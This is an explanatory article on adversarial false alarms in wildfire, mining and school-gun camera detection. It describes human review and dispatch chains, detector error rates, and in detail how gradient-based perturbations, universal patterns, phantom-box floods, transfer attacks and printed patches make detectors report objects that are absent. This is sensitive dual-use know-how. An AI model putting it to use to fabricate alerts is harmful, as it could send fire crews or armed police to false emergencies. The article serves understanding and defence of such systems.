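# Adversarial false alarms in camera surveillance: how altered images can trigger emergency responses

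## How does a camera image lead to an emergency response?

Fire services, environmental agencies and schools use software to monitor more camera and satellite images than their staff could watch. The software searches each image for one kind of target, such as wildfire smoke, a rainforest mining pit or a gun in a corridor, and alerts someone when it finds a match. In an adversarial false alarm, someone alters the image, or the scene in front of the camera, to make the software report a target that is not there. If the people who receive the alert believe it, they may send a fire engine, a helicopter or armed police to a place where nothing is happening.

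An *alert* is the software's automatic report that it has found its target, before anyone has checked it. A *false alarm* is an alert, or a response to one, for an event that is not happening. A *dispatch* is the decision to send crews, aircraft, inspectors or police. Depending on the system, a dispatch can come seconds or weeks after an alert, and one or more people may handle the alert in between.

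### From the tower to the fire engine

ALERTCalifornia is a wildfire camera network that the University of California San Diego runs with the state fire agency, Cal Fire, and other partners. By October 2026 it had nearly 1,300 cameras and processed more than 7 million images a day, according to Burke (2026), in *AI-powered camera in Corral Canyon strengthens wildfire detection*. Government Technology's *AI Cameras Are Spotting California Wildfires Before Humans Call 911* describes an alert from the network at 2:33 on a July morning, for a fire near Auburn, in the foothills east of Sacramento. Nobody had called 911. Staff at Cal Fire's Grass Valley command centre verified the alert and sent engines, and the crews put the fire out before it spread beyond a patch 30 feet square.

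An image like the one from Auburn comes from a camera that turns in a full circle day and night, taking 12 frames per turn. Each turn takes two minutes, so the camera has a gap of about that long between views of the same hillside. Nobody makes a decision at this stage unless a trained firefighter takes over the controls and points the camera.

The frames then travel over a data link to the computers that analyse them, though some systems analyse them before sending any. *Wildfire Smoke Detection System* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a design in which the detector runs on the camera or on a small computer nearby, and only suspicious clips go on to a central platform. No one makes a decision at this stage either, but the layout determines where an intruder would have to get in to change a picture before the detector processes it.

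The *detector* is a model that marks regions of an image and scores how likely each is to contain smoke. The system issues an alert when a score exceeds the *confidence threshold*, a level set in advance for all images. No person judges the individual image at this stage. Where several ALERTCalifornia cameras cover the same ground, the software also compares their angles to locate the smoke.

A *reviewer*, the person who looks at an alert and confirms or cancels it, sees nothing until this point. In California the reviewers work in Cal Fire's 21 dispatch centres and in regional intelligence centres. KESQ's *How firefighters are leveraging artificial intelligence technology to detect wildfires* explains that a red box on the screen marks the suspected smoke, and staff zoom in, turn to other cameras and heat-detecting satellites, or ask people on the ground. In *Everybody Goes Home*, an episode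 of the podcast Tools and Weapons with Brad Smith, the network's founder, Neal Driscoll, says the software only flags a change in the picture, and a person works out whether it is fire, sea fog or a dust devil.

Pano AI, a company with more than 1,400 cameras in 17 US states, has its own analysts review detections before it alerts fire agencies. In March 2026 its software flagged what looked like smoke in Arizona's Coconino National Forest. *Oregon and other states across the wildfire-prone Western US are using AI* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) reports that analysts ruled out cloud and dust, then told the state forest service and the electric utility, and that firefighters held the blaze to under 7 acres. The first reviewer therefore works for the vendor, and the agency that receives the alert can still question it.

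The dispatcher decides whether to send anyone and how much to send. The cameras cannot send engines or aircraft on their own. In KTVU's *Cal Fire tests AI program for fighting wildfires*, a Cal Fire chief says this decision is made by "a trained fire captain, or a trained communications operator". Axios' *How AI helps spot wildfires before 911 calls* (2026) also describes human operators reviewing alerts before crews deploy. Phillip SeLegue, the Cal Fire chief who oversees the camera system, gave a slightly different account in August 2026. He told Tracy (2026), in *How satellites and AI cameras are detecting wildfires*, that his agency trusts the system enough to be "already starting the process of sending resources" when a detection arrives.

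Both accounts can be true, since checking a screen takes seconds and a dispatcher can recall a fire engine. But SeLegue's remark suggests that review and dispatch overlap in urgent cases. If the engine leaves while a reviewer is still zooming in, the review can shorten the response to a false alarm but can't prevent it.

The fire crew makes the last check, which is often the only one that does not depend on an image. But firefighters have usually seen the supposed fire before they leave the station, because dispatchers share the live camera feed, according to *The first five minutes* (Mori, 2026). Mori wrote the article for Microsoft, which helps to develop the software.

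### Boxes, scores and errors

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the brightness of red, green and blue. A detector passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic. Developers train the detector by adjusting this arithmetic step by step until its output on example images matches the answers people have marked on them.

*Image-based Early Detection System for Wildfires* (Ranadive, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical smoke detector. The company Alchera collected 90,000 images from 400 mountain cameras, and its staff labelled them by drawing boxes around the smoke. The trained network condenses each new image into several coarser grids, some fine enough for a distant wisp and others suited to a large plume. For each point on a grid, it computes a score for "wildfire" and four numbers that place the sides of a box. Detectors of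 this kind then discard low-scoring boxes and merge overlapping ones, leaving a handful of boxes or none.

This method is poorly suited to smoke because smoke, unlike a car, has no clear outline. It thins out gradually, so two careful people may draw quite different boxes around the same plume. Wang and colleagues found that recognising smoke depends largely on fine differences in colour, transparency and texture, which some otherwise strong networks capture poorly. Early smoke is faint, so a smoke detector has to react to faint cues.

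The system raises an alert when a score reaches the threshold. *Wildfire Detection With Deep Learning* (Gonçalves, Brandão and Ferreira, 2024) sets the threshold at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Lowering it catches more fires but also produces more false alarms. The invented counts below show how to measure the results for 10,000 images, 100 of which contain smoke.

| | Smoke present | No smoke | Total |
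|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 true positives | 300 false positives | 390 |
| No alert | 10 false negatives | 9,600 true negatives | 9,610 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of images with smoke that the detector flags (90 out of 100, or 90%). *Precision* is the share of alerts that are correct (90 out of 390, or 23%). The *false positive rate* is the share of smokeless images that trigger an alert (300 out of 9,900, or 3%). Because smokeless images are so much more common, a detector that wrongly flags only 3% of them can still be wrong in more than three quarters of its alerts. Gonçalves and colleagues use "false alarm rate" for the share of alerts that are false, which would be 77% here, but a reader might take it to mean the 3% false positive rate.

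Alchera's detector did much better in a test. On 41,134 images it produced 10,690 true positives, 2,205 false positives, 1,234 false negatives and 27,005 true negatives, which gives a recall of 89.6% and a precision of 82.9%. But 29% of those images showed wildfire smoke, far more than any camera sees in normal use. The false positive rate was 7.5%, which would produce about half a million false alerts a day from 7 million smokeless images. ALERTCalifornia uses different software, so this is not an estimate of its false alerts, and a single fog bank would account for a great many of the images. Still, the calculation shows why a detector that looks accurate in a test needs further filters and people to check its alerts.

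Missed smoke and false positives also have different consequences. Smoke that a detector misses usually grows, and the detector catches it in a later frame. During two months of live use in 2022, Alchera's system found 60.5% of 869 smoke events within a minute, 86.9% within five minutes, and the rest later. A miss therefore tends to delay detection by minutes, which still matters in a fire. A false positive takes up a reviewer's attention immediately. Wang and colleagues accept some false alarms in exchange for high recall, but warn that any increase heavily burdens staff. This trade-off also helps anyone who wants to fabricate an alert, because a low detection threshold is easier to cross.

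### Forests, mines and schools

Officials still learn of most Californian wildfires from phone calls. In 2024, cameras detected 1,668 of the 7,553 wildfires in Cal Fire's territory, including 636 before anyone had called 911. The number detected before a 911 call rose to 915 in 2025, according to Connecticut Public's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026). The cameras help most at night and in remote areas, because nobody is likely to call. In those conditions, there is also no passer-by who can quickly contradict a false alert. Anyone may watch the camera feeds online, but ALERTCalifornia limits the detection tool to authorised and trained emergency staff.

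Portugal's CICLOPE system had 144 towers and more than 50 control centres in 2023, according to its developer, INOV. The national guard, the GNR, views the pictures and steers the cameras from its district commands. It also uses human lookouts. In May 2025 it opened 80 watch posts with 320 operators and planned 150 more for the summer, alongside 147 forest cameras, as reported in Comércio e Notícias' *GNR ativa 80 postos de vigia* (2025).

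CICLOPE's automatic detection, as Gonçalves and colleagues described it in 2024, was simpler than a trained detector. It used a fixed rule to compare video frames and pick out regions that suddenly became brighter or darker. A sound and an on-screen signal then prompted an operator to confirm or reject the alert. The interior ministry also lists identifying false fire reports among the purposes of the Portuguese cameras, according to Agroportal.

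Satellite monitoring of illegal gold mining in the Amazon is slower. Mining strips the forest and leaves bare ground and discoloured ponds, which are visible from orbit. Amazon Mining Watch, a project of several non-profit organisations, uses a trained model to mark likely mines in images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose sharpest pixels are each ten metres across on the ground. The model cannot distinguish licensed mines from illegal ones, so somebody has to compare the location with official permits, and an enforcement agency has to decide whether to inspect the site. The agency does not have to decide within minutes and can normally wait for another image.

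School gun detection allows the least time of all. Companies such as ZeroEyes and Omnilert run detectors on the security cameras that American schools already own. ZeroEyes sends each detection to its own monitoring centre, where staff look at the picture before they notify the school and the police. Wildfire smoke detection works in much the same way, but here the reviewer may have only a blurred object in someone's hand to go on, and the people who respond carry guns. A human check does not guarantee a good outcome. In October 2025, police handcuffed a student at Kenwood High School, near Baltimore, after software mistook a bag of crisps for a gun.

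### Why clouds and chimneys set off alerts

Detectors raise false alarms every day without any attacker. Fog and thin cloud share most of the features that detectors use to recognise smoke. They are pale, soft-edged and partly transparent, and they drift. In dry country, dust causes the same confusion. Gonçalves and colleagues used 3,949 false-alarm images recorded by CICLOPE between 2018 and 2021. Clouds or fog caused 3,231 of these alarms, and shadows and shifting light over fields and forest caused the other 718. The false alarms clustered between eight and ten in the morning, whereas most of the real ones came between eleven and five. An experienced operator can use this pattern, and will probably check more carefully before treating a white patch in a valley at half past eight in the morning as smoke.

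Chimneys present a different difficulty because the detector correctly identifies smoke, but the smoke doesn't come from a forest fire. Steam from the Geysers, a group of geothermal fields in Sonoma County, set off alerts in California until developers trained the software to ignore it. A planned burn looks like a wildfire, and the image doesn't show that someone has a permit for it. To recognise cases like these, reviewers need local knowledge more than good eyesight.

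Developers reduce such errors mainly by training and testing on more of the kinds of images their models misclassify. Of the 50,735 images in the test collection that Wang and colleagues released, only 3,588 show smoke, and many of the others contain objects that resemble it. Gonçalves and colleagues added a second network that re-examines CICLOPE's alerts. On stored images it reached 99.7% accuracy, and only 0.20% of the alerts it confirmed were false. These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the network could have learned in part to tell one landscape from another. The names of the image sets suggest that the false alarms all came from around Leiria and at least some of the real ones from Castelo Branco.

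### Errors that somebody causes

An *adversarial perturbation* is a change someone makes to an input so that a model gives a wrong output. In an image, it can be a pattern spread over the whole picture, too faint for a person to notice. Researchers limit its strength with a *perturbation budget* (ε), the largest change they allow to any pixel. For example, a budget of 8/255 lets each colour value move by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. Attackers compute the pattern from the model's responses. A *fabrication attack* uses such a change to make a detector report a target that is absent, and a *hiding attack* makes it miss one that is present.

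A natural false alarm and one caused by an attacker can look identical to the reviewer, who sees a red box with a score in both cases. Past errors are more useful for predicting the natural kind. Fog, for example, returns to the same valleys at the same hours, so developers can collect examples and retrain the detector. An attacker, however, can choose the camera and the hour, and can try again after a failure. Precision and recall offer little guidance about attacks because they measure performance on ordinary images. A detector that almost never mistakes a cloud for smoke may still be fooled by a pattern designed to defeat it. A faint perturbation can be easier to recognize as a false alarm than fog, because the box may surround a plainly empty hillside. A reviewer could dismiss that alarm at once, or could assume that the software has detected smoke too thin for a person to see.

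## How can a tiny change to an image make a detector see something that is not there?

A detector's score depends on more than a million brightness values in the image. Changing one of them by a few steps does almost nothing. But an attacker who knows whether to raise or lower each value to increase the score can change all of them slightly, and the effects add up. The attacker can work this out with the same calculation that developers use to train a detector. This method requires the ability to alter the image data. Placing patches in the real scene or shining light on it doesn't require that access, but has its own difficulties.

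### Training in reverse

To train a detector, developers give it a labelled image and compute a *loss*, a number that measures how far its output is from the right answer. They then compute the *gradient*, a list of how steeply the loss would rise or fall with a slight increase in each of the model's millions of weights. A computer calculates the whole list in one backward pass through the layers, without testing the weights one at a time. The developers shift each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeat the process with the next images.

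An attacker can leave the weights alone and compute the same kind of list for the pixels. *TOG* (Chow, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes its attacks as this reversal of training, in which the image changes instead of the model. For an image of 640 by 640 pixels with three colour values each, the list has 1,228,800 entries. A positive entry means brightening that value raises the score, and a negative entry means darkening it does.

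Let s(x) be the score that the detector gives to the target, say smoke, in image x, with every brightness value on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker looks for an altered image x' that solves this problem:

maximise s(x'), subject to |x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every brightness value i

Every value of x' also has to stay between 0 and 1, or the result would not be an image. The perturbation budget ε does not limit how many values the attacker changes, so it makes sense to change nearly all of them by the full allowance. The *fast gradient sign method* does this in one step:

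x' = x + ε · sign(∇s(x))

Here ∇s(x) is the gradient, and "sign" replaces each of its entries with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is zero). Each value with a nonzero entry therefore moves by exactly ε, up where brightening helps and down where darkening helps. The size of the entry makes no difference, so a pixel that barely matters moves as far as one that matters a lot. According to *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024), Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published the method in 2015 for classifiers, which give a whole image a single label.

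The weakness of a single step is that the slopes are accurate only near the starting image. Once the pixels have moved, some directions may have reversed. *Projected gradient descent*, which Pham and colleagues credit to Madry and others in 2018, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇s(xₜ))]

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection, Π, brings any value that is more than ε from the original back to that limit. The name says "descent" because the usual version lowers a loss, whereas this one raises a score, but the procedure is the same. It doesn't need many steps. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (Liang and Pun, 2026) found in tests on three image collections that ten steps achieved nearly as much as fifty.

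### A worked example

Suppose a simple detector multiplies each of the 1,228,800 brightness values by a weight of either +0.0003 or −0.0003 and adds up the results to get a score s. It turns the score into a probability with the standard formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). On a picture of an empty hillside, the score is −3.89, which means a 2% probability of smoke.

For this detector the gradient is just the list of weights. With ε = 4/255, the attacker brightens every value that has a positive weight by four steps and darkens all the others by four. Each change adds 0.0003 × 4/255 to the score. Together they add

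1,228,800 × 0.0003 × 4/255 ≈ 5.8

The score rises to about 1.9, and the probability of smoke to about 87%.

If a coin toss instead decides whether each value goes up or down by four steps, about half the changes raise the score, the other half lower it, and they nearly cancel out. The remaining effect typically grows with the square root of the number of values, which here is about 1,109, so the score moves by around 1,109 × 0.0003 × 4/255 ≈ 0.005. That typically moves the probability from 2% to about 2.01% or 1.99%. A person would see much the same faint grain in both pictures, but the aligned pattern changes the score about 1,100 times as much. Ordinary camera noise almost never causes such an error because its changes mostly cancel out too.

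| Largest change (steps out of 255) | Added to the score | Probability of smoke |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 2 | 2.9 | 27% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 61% |
| 4 | 5.8 | 87% |

With a confidence threshold of 0.5, three steps would be enough to set off an alert.

The example shows why many small changes can add up, but not how vulnerable a real detector is. The weights are invented, and the result depends on their size. In a trained network, the slopes differ widely from pixel to pixel and change as the image changes, so the score may climb quickly and then level off. A box on one hillside depends mostly on the pixels around it, which leaves the attacker fewer values to change. Pixels that are already pure white can't get brighter. A real detector also computes thousands of scores for each image and then discards most of them.

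### Thousands of candidate boxes

Most modern detectors, like Alchera's, score boxes across several grids. YOLO ("You Only Look Once") is a widely used family of such models. Its fifth version, YOLOv5, divides a 640 × 640 image into grids of 80 × 80, 40 × 40 and 20 × 20 cells and proposes three boxes per cell. This produces 25,200 *candidates* for every image, even one of an empty sky.

Each candidate box has a position, a size, and an *objectness* score, which is the estimated probability that the box contains any object. It also has a probability for each class, such as "car" or "dog". The software multiplies the objectness score by the highest class probability and discards the candidate if the result is below the confidence threshold.

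Several neighbouring candidate boxes usually score above the threshold for a real object, so the software removes the duplicates by *non-maximum suppression* (NMS). It keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes until it has kept or deleted them all. NMS offers little protection against fabrication because it compares boxes only with one another. If a false box on a hillside overlaps no other box, NMS keeps it.

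### How TOG raises objectness

The TOG attacks of Chow and colleagues apply projected gradient descent to detectors. The version of the fabrication attack that is easiest to follow comes from a longer paper by the same team, Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*. It uses only the part of the loss that concerns objectness, and computes it as if the right answer for the image were "nothing here":

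xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, ∅))]

The symbol ∅ stands for an empty list of objects. Training on a picture of an empty hillside lowers this loss, which pushes down the objectness of every candidate. The attacker raises the loss instead, so the objectness of the candidates goes up. Changing the plus sign to a minus turns the formula into a hiding attack.

The team tested three types of detector. YOLOv3 and SSD find and classify objects in one stage, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object and then classifies them. The team used everyday photographs from two public collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, with a budget of about 8/255. They measured damage by *mean average precision* (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall over many thresholds and averages the result over all classes. Fabrication cut the mAP of one YOLOv3 model from 83.4 to 0.25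 and that of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 1.2. The mAP fell below 1.5 in all six combinations of detector and image collection.

Nearly every pixel changed, but the altered photographs still looked much like the originals. Computing the change and running the detector on the result took 0.4 to 1.7 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card. A wildfire camera takes a frame about every ten seconds, so an attacker with full knowledge of the model could in principle compute a new pattern for each frame. However, the test images were smaller than many camera frames, and larger images would take longer.

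Missed objects and false ones can both lower mAP, so Chow and colleagues also counted the detected objects. The fabrication attack sharply increased that number on the three detectors they plotted, over a range of confidence thresholds. In one example, a photograph of a person on a bicycle filled with high-confidence boxes around nothing, which any reviewer would find odd.

### Choosing what appears

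Raising objectness produces boxes, but it does not let the attacker choose their labels. This would hardly matter for a detector whose only class is smoke, but someone who wants a general-purpose detector to report a dog where there is none needs to control the label too. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to choose the class, which also works on images that contain no objects.

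The method starts with a second picture, the guide, which contains a dog. The attacker runs both pictures through the detector and records their *features*, the intermediate grids of numbers that the layers compute before the final scores. Most of the guide's features describe other things in the picture, such as grass or furniture. To isolate the dog, the method gives more weight to features that raise the "dog" score and to places where the features respond strongly. It then adjusts the victim image, within the budget, until its features at those places resemble the guide's. The rest of the detector processes these dog-like features as usual and draws a box.

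The team attacked 1,000 COCO photographs, using eight target classes, and 1,000 driving scenes from the BDD100K collection, using six. An attack succeeded if the detector reported the target class at a threshold of 0.5. With a budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded on the COCO photographs 99.8% of the time against YOLOv5 and 42.1% of the time against Faster R-CNN. At half that budget, it still nearly always worked against YOLOv5 but rarely against Faster R-CNN.

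| Largest change (steps out of 255) | Success against YOLOv5 | Success against Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.3% | 0.8% |
| 8 | 96.1% | 8.0% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 26.6% |
| 16 | 99.8% | 42.1% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 51.0% |

Four steps were more than enough in the worked example, but here they worked only about half the time on YOLOv5 and almost never on Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues suspect that YOLOv5's features are easier to shift. But the detector's design can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate against Faster R-CNN was 90.5% on the driving scenes.

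The team also adapted TOG to raise objectness and one chosen class score together. This worked in 17.2% of attempts on Faster R-CNN and only 0.2% on YOLOv5, perhaps because the two goals require conflicting changes to the pixels. An attack that greatly lowers a detector's mAP may therefore be nearly useless for producing one particular false report.

Each pattern described so far fits one image. The team also computed *universal perturbations*, single patterns that an attacker can add to any image, and tried them on 200 new pictures from each collection. They worked on 78.8% of the COCO pictures against YOLOv5 and 42.6% against Faster R-CNN. On driving scenes the figures were 97.4% and 89.3%, which the team attributes to how similar those scenes are to one another. A fixed camera that returns to the same hillside every two minutes produces even more similar pictures, so a reusable pattern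 might work well against it, though these experiments did not include such a camera. When the team amplified the universal patterns to make them visible, rough outlines of a bird, a cat or a person appeared, so the patterns evidently contain something like a faint drawing of the target.

### Flooding the detector with phantom boxes

Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues (2022), in *Phantom Sponges*, used a universal perturbation for a different purpose, to slow the detector down. Scoring the candidates takes the same time for every image of a given size, but NMS takes longer the more boxes it has to compare. The attack is therefore designed to push as many candidates as possible over the confidence threshold. It also shrinks the boxes so that they overlap less and NMS deletes fewer of them.

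The calculation gives credit for raising a candidate's score toward the threshold but not for raising it further, because the workload grows with the number of boxes, not with their scores. Many phantoms therefore probably score just high enough to count, and a slightly stricter threshold might remove them. An attacker who expected this could aim for higher scores from the start.

The team computed the pattern from 1,500 driving images and tested it on 500 others. Against YOLOv5, it raised the average number of boxes that reached NMS from about 80 to 19,200, and the detector found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A gentler setting added about 9,000 boxes and preserved 77% of the original detections, mostly by placing the false boxes towards the image edges, away from the road. In a test on video clips, the stronger pattern cut the processing speed from about 40 frames a second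 to 16. Random coloured noise of the same strength did not work and made NMS slightly faster, which is consistent with the worked example.

These budgets are not comparable with the ones above because Shapira and colleagues limited the total change over the whole image, which let some pixels change much more than others. They acknowledge that stronger patterns are easier to see.

*Groundswell*, a later attack described in the survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), raised the number of boxes on a small YOLOv5 model from 101 to about 19,000 while steering the phantoms away from real objects. Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10 and RT-DETR, don't use NMS. This removes the bottleneck, but an attacker can still add boxes. *TrackFlood* (2026) uses these boxes to try to overload the tracker, the program that follows objects from one frame to the next. It also computes a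 separate universal pattern for each detector, and describes such patterns as more realistic in practice but generally weaker than ones tailored to each frame.

A wildfire camera has ten seconds to process each frame, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second would not matter. The phantom boxes could matter more, because many of them survive NMS. But thousands of boxes would look like a fault, and would be more likely to bring a technician than a fire engine. An attacker who wanted to cause a dispatch would do better with one box in a believable place.

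### Is it easier to fabricate an object than to hide one?

Causing a false alert should be easier than hiding a real object. A false alert needs only one box above the threshold, and the attacker can use whichever of the 25,200 candidates is easiest to raise. To hide an object, the attacker has to lower the score of every candidate that covers it. If only the highest-scoring one falls below the threshold, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps a near-duplicate that it would otherwise have deleted.

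But hiding something real is often easier than creating a false detection, because of the starting scores. A candidate on a bare hillside might start with a probability of 0.01%. In the worked example, raising that above 50% would take seven brightness steps, while lowering a 90% detection below 50% would take two. Early smoke is fainter and may barely reach the threshold before the image is altered.

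The experimental results also conflict. Hiding reduced mAP more than fabrication in four of five cases in *TOG*, but fabrication reduced it more in four of six cases in the longer paper by Chow and colleagues. The trained models differed slightly, but the main reason is probably a change in the fabrication attack. The earlier version raised the detector's whole loss, including the parts for box position and class, while the later one concentrated on objectness.

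More recent results suggest that fabrication does more damage than hiding. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, ran both TOG attacks on a standard SSD detector, using three image collections and a limit on total change. On driving scenes, fabrication cut mAP from 79.8 to 21.1, and hiding cut it to 32.7. On simulated views of runways from approaching aircraft, fabrication cut it from 95.1 to 4.3, and hiding to 16.0. On everyday photographs the two attacks were nearly equal, with mAP falling to 1.9 under fabrication and 2.2 under hiding. The team also built two versions of SSD that react less to small changes. For those, which attack did more damage varied by collection.

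mAP is a poor measure for settling this. Many confident false boxes lower it a great deal even if the detector still finds every real object, but one false box on an empty hillside, which could be enough to send out a crew, hardly affects it. None of these three papers includes a direct test, which would compare the smallest change that creates a single false box in an empty image with the smallest change that removes a single true one.

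The argument is therefore plausible but unproven for an attacker who would accept a false box of any kind, anywhere in the image. It is weaker for one who needs the detector to report smoke on a particular ridge, because that attacker cannot choose the easiest candidate from the whole image. Success can also depend heavily on the detector. At the smallest budget Zhang and colleagues tried, fabricating a chosen object worked 60 times as often on YOLOv5 as on Faster R-CNN.

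### What if the attacker does not have the model?

All the attacks so far are white-box attacks, because computing them requires the detector's weights. Chow and colleagues call their universal pattern a black-box attack because adding it to a new image requires no further access, but they needed the weights to compute it. A company's smoke detector is not normally public. An attacker without access to it can compute the pattern on a *surrogate*, a different model that is available, and hope that the pattern *transfers*, meaning that it also fools the company's detector.

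In the worked example, if the surrogate's slopes have the same sign as the target's for a share p of the brightness values, the gain shrinks from 5.8 to 5.8 × (2p − 1). If half the signs agree, as expected by chance, the attacker gains nothing. If three quarters agree, the probability of smoke rises from 2% to 27%. To reach 50%, the attacker needs agreement on about 84% of the values with a budget of 4/255, or 67% with 8/255. A larger budget can make up for a poorer surrogate, but it also makes the pattern more visible.

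In early tests, attacks made for one detector had mixed results on others. Chow and colleagues tested untargeted attacks, which try to cause errors of any kind. Images that severely reduced the accuracy of Faster R-CNN lowered the mAP of one SSD model only from 76.1 to 75.8, although both models used the same basic network to extract features. Transfer worked better in the other direction, where images made for a higher-resolution SSD cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 67.4 to 36.0. The pattern that Shapira and colleagues computed on YOLOv5 did not slow down YOLOv3 or YOLOv4, where only about ten boxes or fewer reached NMS. It hid objects instead of fabricating them, making both models miss at least 90% of the objects they had found before. A pattern computed on all three versions together sent more than 11,000 boxes to NMS in each of them. So an attacker does not need to know which model is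 in use, provided it is among those used to make the pattern.

The choice of surrogate also matters. In the hiding attacks of Pham and colleagues, images made with the largest YOLOv8 model cut the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 27.9 to 5.3, while images made with the smallest cut the mAP of the largest YOLOv8 only from 40.0 to 29.5. The difference may come from the amount of distortion rather than the size of the surrogate, because the method adds more distortion to fool a larger model, and a stronger pattern would be expected to transfer better.

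The results of Liang and Pun support that doubt, since they achieved strong transfer from small models. They adapted a method that works well against classifiers. At each step, the attacker makes several randomly shuffled, rotated or resized copies of the image and averages their gradients, so that the pattern does not depend on the peculiarities of one model. A picture of a cat should still be labelled "cat" after it is cut up and rearranged, but a detector's correct boxes move with the pieces. Earlier attempts left the boxes in place, so the gradients pointed in the wrong directions. Liang and Pun corrected this by moving the boxes with the image. The table gives the mAP of four detectors on 5,000 COCO images, under attacks computed on a small YOLOv5 with a budget of 10/255.

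| Target model | No attack | Boxes left in place | Boxes moved with the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12 | 50.9 | 16.1 | 3.1 |
| RT-DETR | 51.9 | 19.3 | 5.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 33.7 | 10.7 | 1.3 |
| SSD | 24.9 | 17.2 | 10.6 |

These results suggest that a different architecture is not reliable protection. But the attacks were untargeted, and a fall in mAP could mean that the detector missed real objects, reported false ones, or both. The models also had much in common, since they all detect the same everyday objects in the same kind of photograph. A detector that a company has trained on its own pictures of mountains and smoke may react to small pixel changes less like any model that an attacker can download.

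Attacks with a narrower goal still transfer unevenly between detectors. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested visible patches that hide pedestrians from roadside cameras. A patch made for YOLOv5 worked in 87% of cases on the older YOLOv2, but patches made for YOLO models worked in only 4% to 30% of cases on Faster R-CNN. Success again depended on the direction of transfer. Patches made for a detector based on the transformer, a newer type of network, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while YOLO patches fooled that detector 16% to 62% of the time.

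There is much less evidence on whether a fabricated object transfers to other models. Both papers by Chow and colleagues illustrate this with only the photograph of the cyclist. False boxes made for one SSD model also appeared on the other SSD, in smaller numbers. The attack also fooled one version of YOLOv3 but failed on the other. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes a more worrying method called *Steal Now and Attack Later*, in which the attacker collects reusable pieces of adversarial pattern in advance and then combines them into an image. It produced ghost objects on several common detectors and on Google's commercial Vision service, without prior knowledge of the target model. Keeping a model secret therefore does not guarantee protection against fabricated detections, although producing a ghost object of any kind is easier than producing convincing smoke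 on a chosen hillside.

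## Can an attacker cause a false detection without access to the image data?

An attacker who cannot reach the image data can still put a printed pattern in front of the camera, or disturb the camera with light, heat or radio waves. Researchers have used both approaches to make detectors report objects that were not there, mostly stop signs and pedestrians. The printed patterns worked from as far as 25 metres, but a wildfire camera monitors hillsides kilometres away, where the same pattern would be smaller than a pixel.

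### Why faint patterns get lost

The perturbations in the previous section changed each brightness value by a few steps. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) states that nobody can carry out such attacks in the physical world. One reason is that a print on a wall doesn't line up with the camera's pixels. Suppose someone prints a pattern of tiny squares, each randomly eight brightness steps lighter or darker than the wall. From far enough away, each camera pixel covers a block of ten by ten squares and records their average. The light and dark squares mostly cancel out, typically leaving a difference of 0.8 of a step from the wall's brightness, and the camera rounds most of that away.

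Other conditions also alter the pattern. Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, a passing cloud changes the brightness by far more than eight steps, and a pattern looks narrower from the side. Video compression discards fine detail first. Camera movement shifts the pattern into other cells of the detector's grid. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, found that their early patterns failed when the object moved from its original place in the image.

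*Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) measured part of this loss for stickers that hide a stop sign from YOLOv3. With outdoor backgrounds, the stickers worked on 73% of simulated pictures but in only 53% of real video frames. Indoors there was no loss (89% and 92%). *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that a printed hiding patch still weakened with distance. The detector's average precision recovered from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back from 0 to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the patch.

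### One pattern for many views

The usual remedy is to optimise a single pattern over many simulated views, a method called *expectation over transformation*. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) writes the altered image as A(x, p, τ), which means the scene x with the patch p placed in it under viewing conditions τ, such as scale, rotation, viewpoint and lighting. With s again standing for the target's score, the attacker looks for the patch that solves this problem:

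maximise the average of s(A(x, p, τ)) over many different τ

The attacker computes a gradient for each simulated view and changes the patch in the average direction. A detail that raises the score from one angle and lowers it from another contributes almost nothing to the average. The remaining features work in nearly every view and tend to be coarse shapes with strong contrast. Eykholt and colleagues encouraged such shapes by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, because their more pixelated patterns became less effective with distance.

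Such a patch can use any printable colour, so it isn't limited to a perturbation budget of a few steps. The attacker can also strengthen it by making it bigger. In simulations by Zhao and colleagues, stickers hid a stop sign from the detector about 90% of the time when they covered a fifth of the sign, and about 97% when they covered a quarter. The researchers add that people notice larger patterns more easily.

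In *Natural AE*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020) tried to make the changes less conspicuous by limiting their area and making them resemble wear from rain and sun. The total change to their road signs was less than a third of that in the most heavily altered earlier signs, yet they still fooled detectors in up to 82% of outdoor tests. These attacks disguised changes to an existing sign, but an attacker who wants to fabricate an object has to add something new to the scene.

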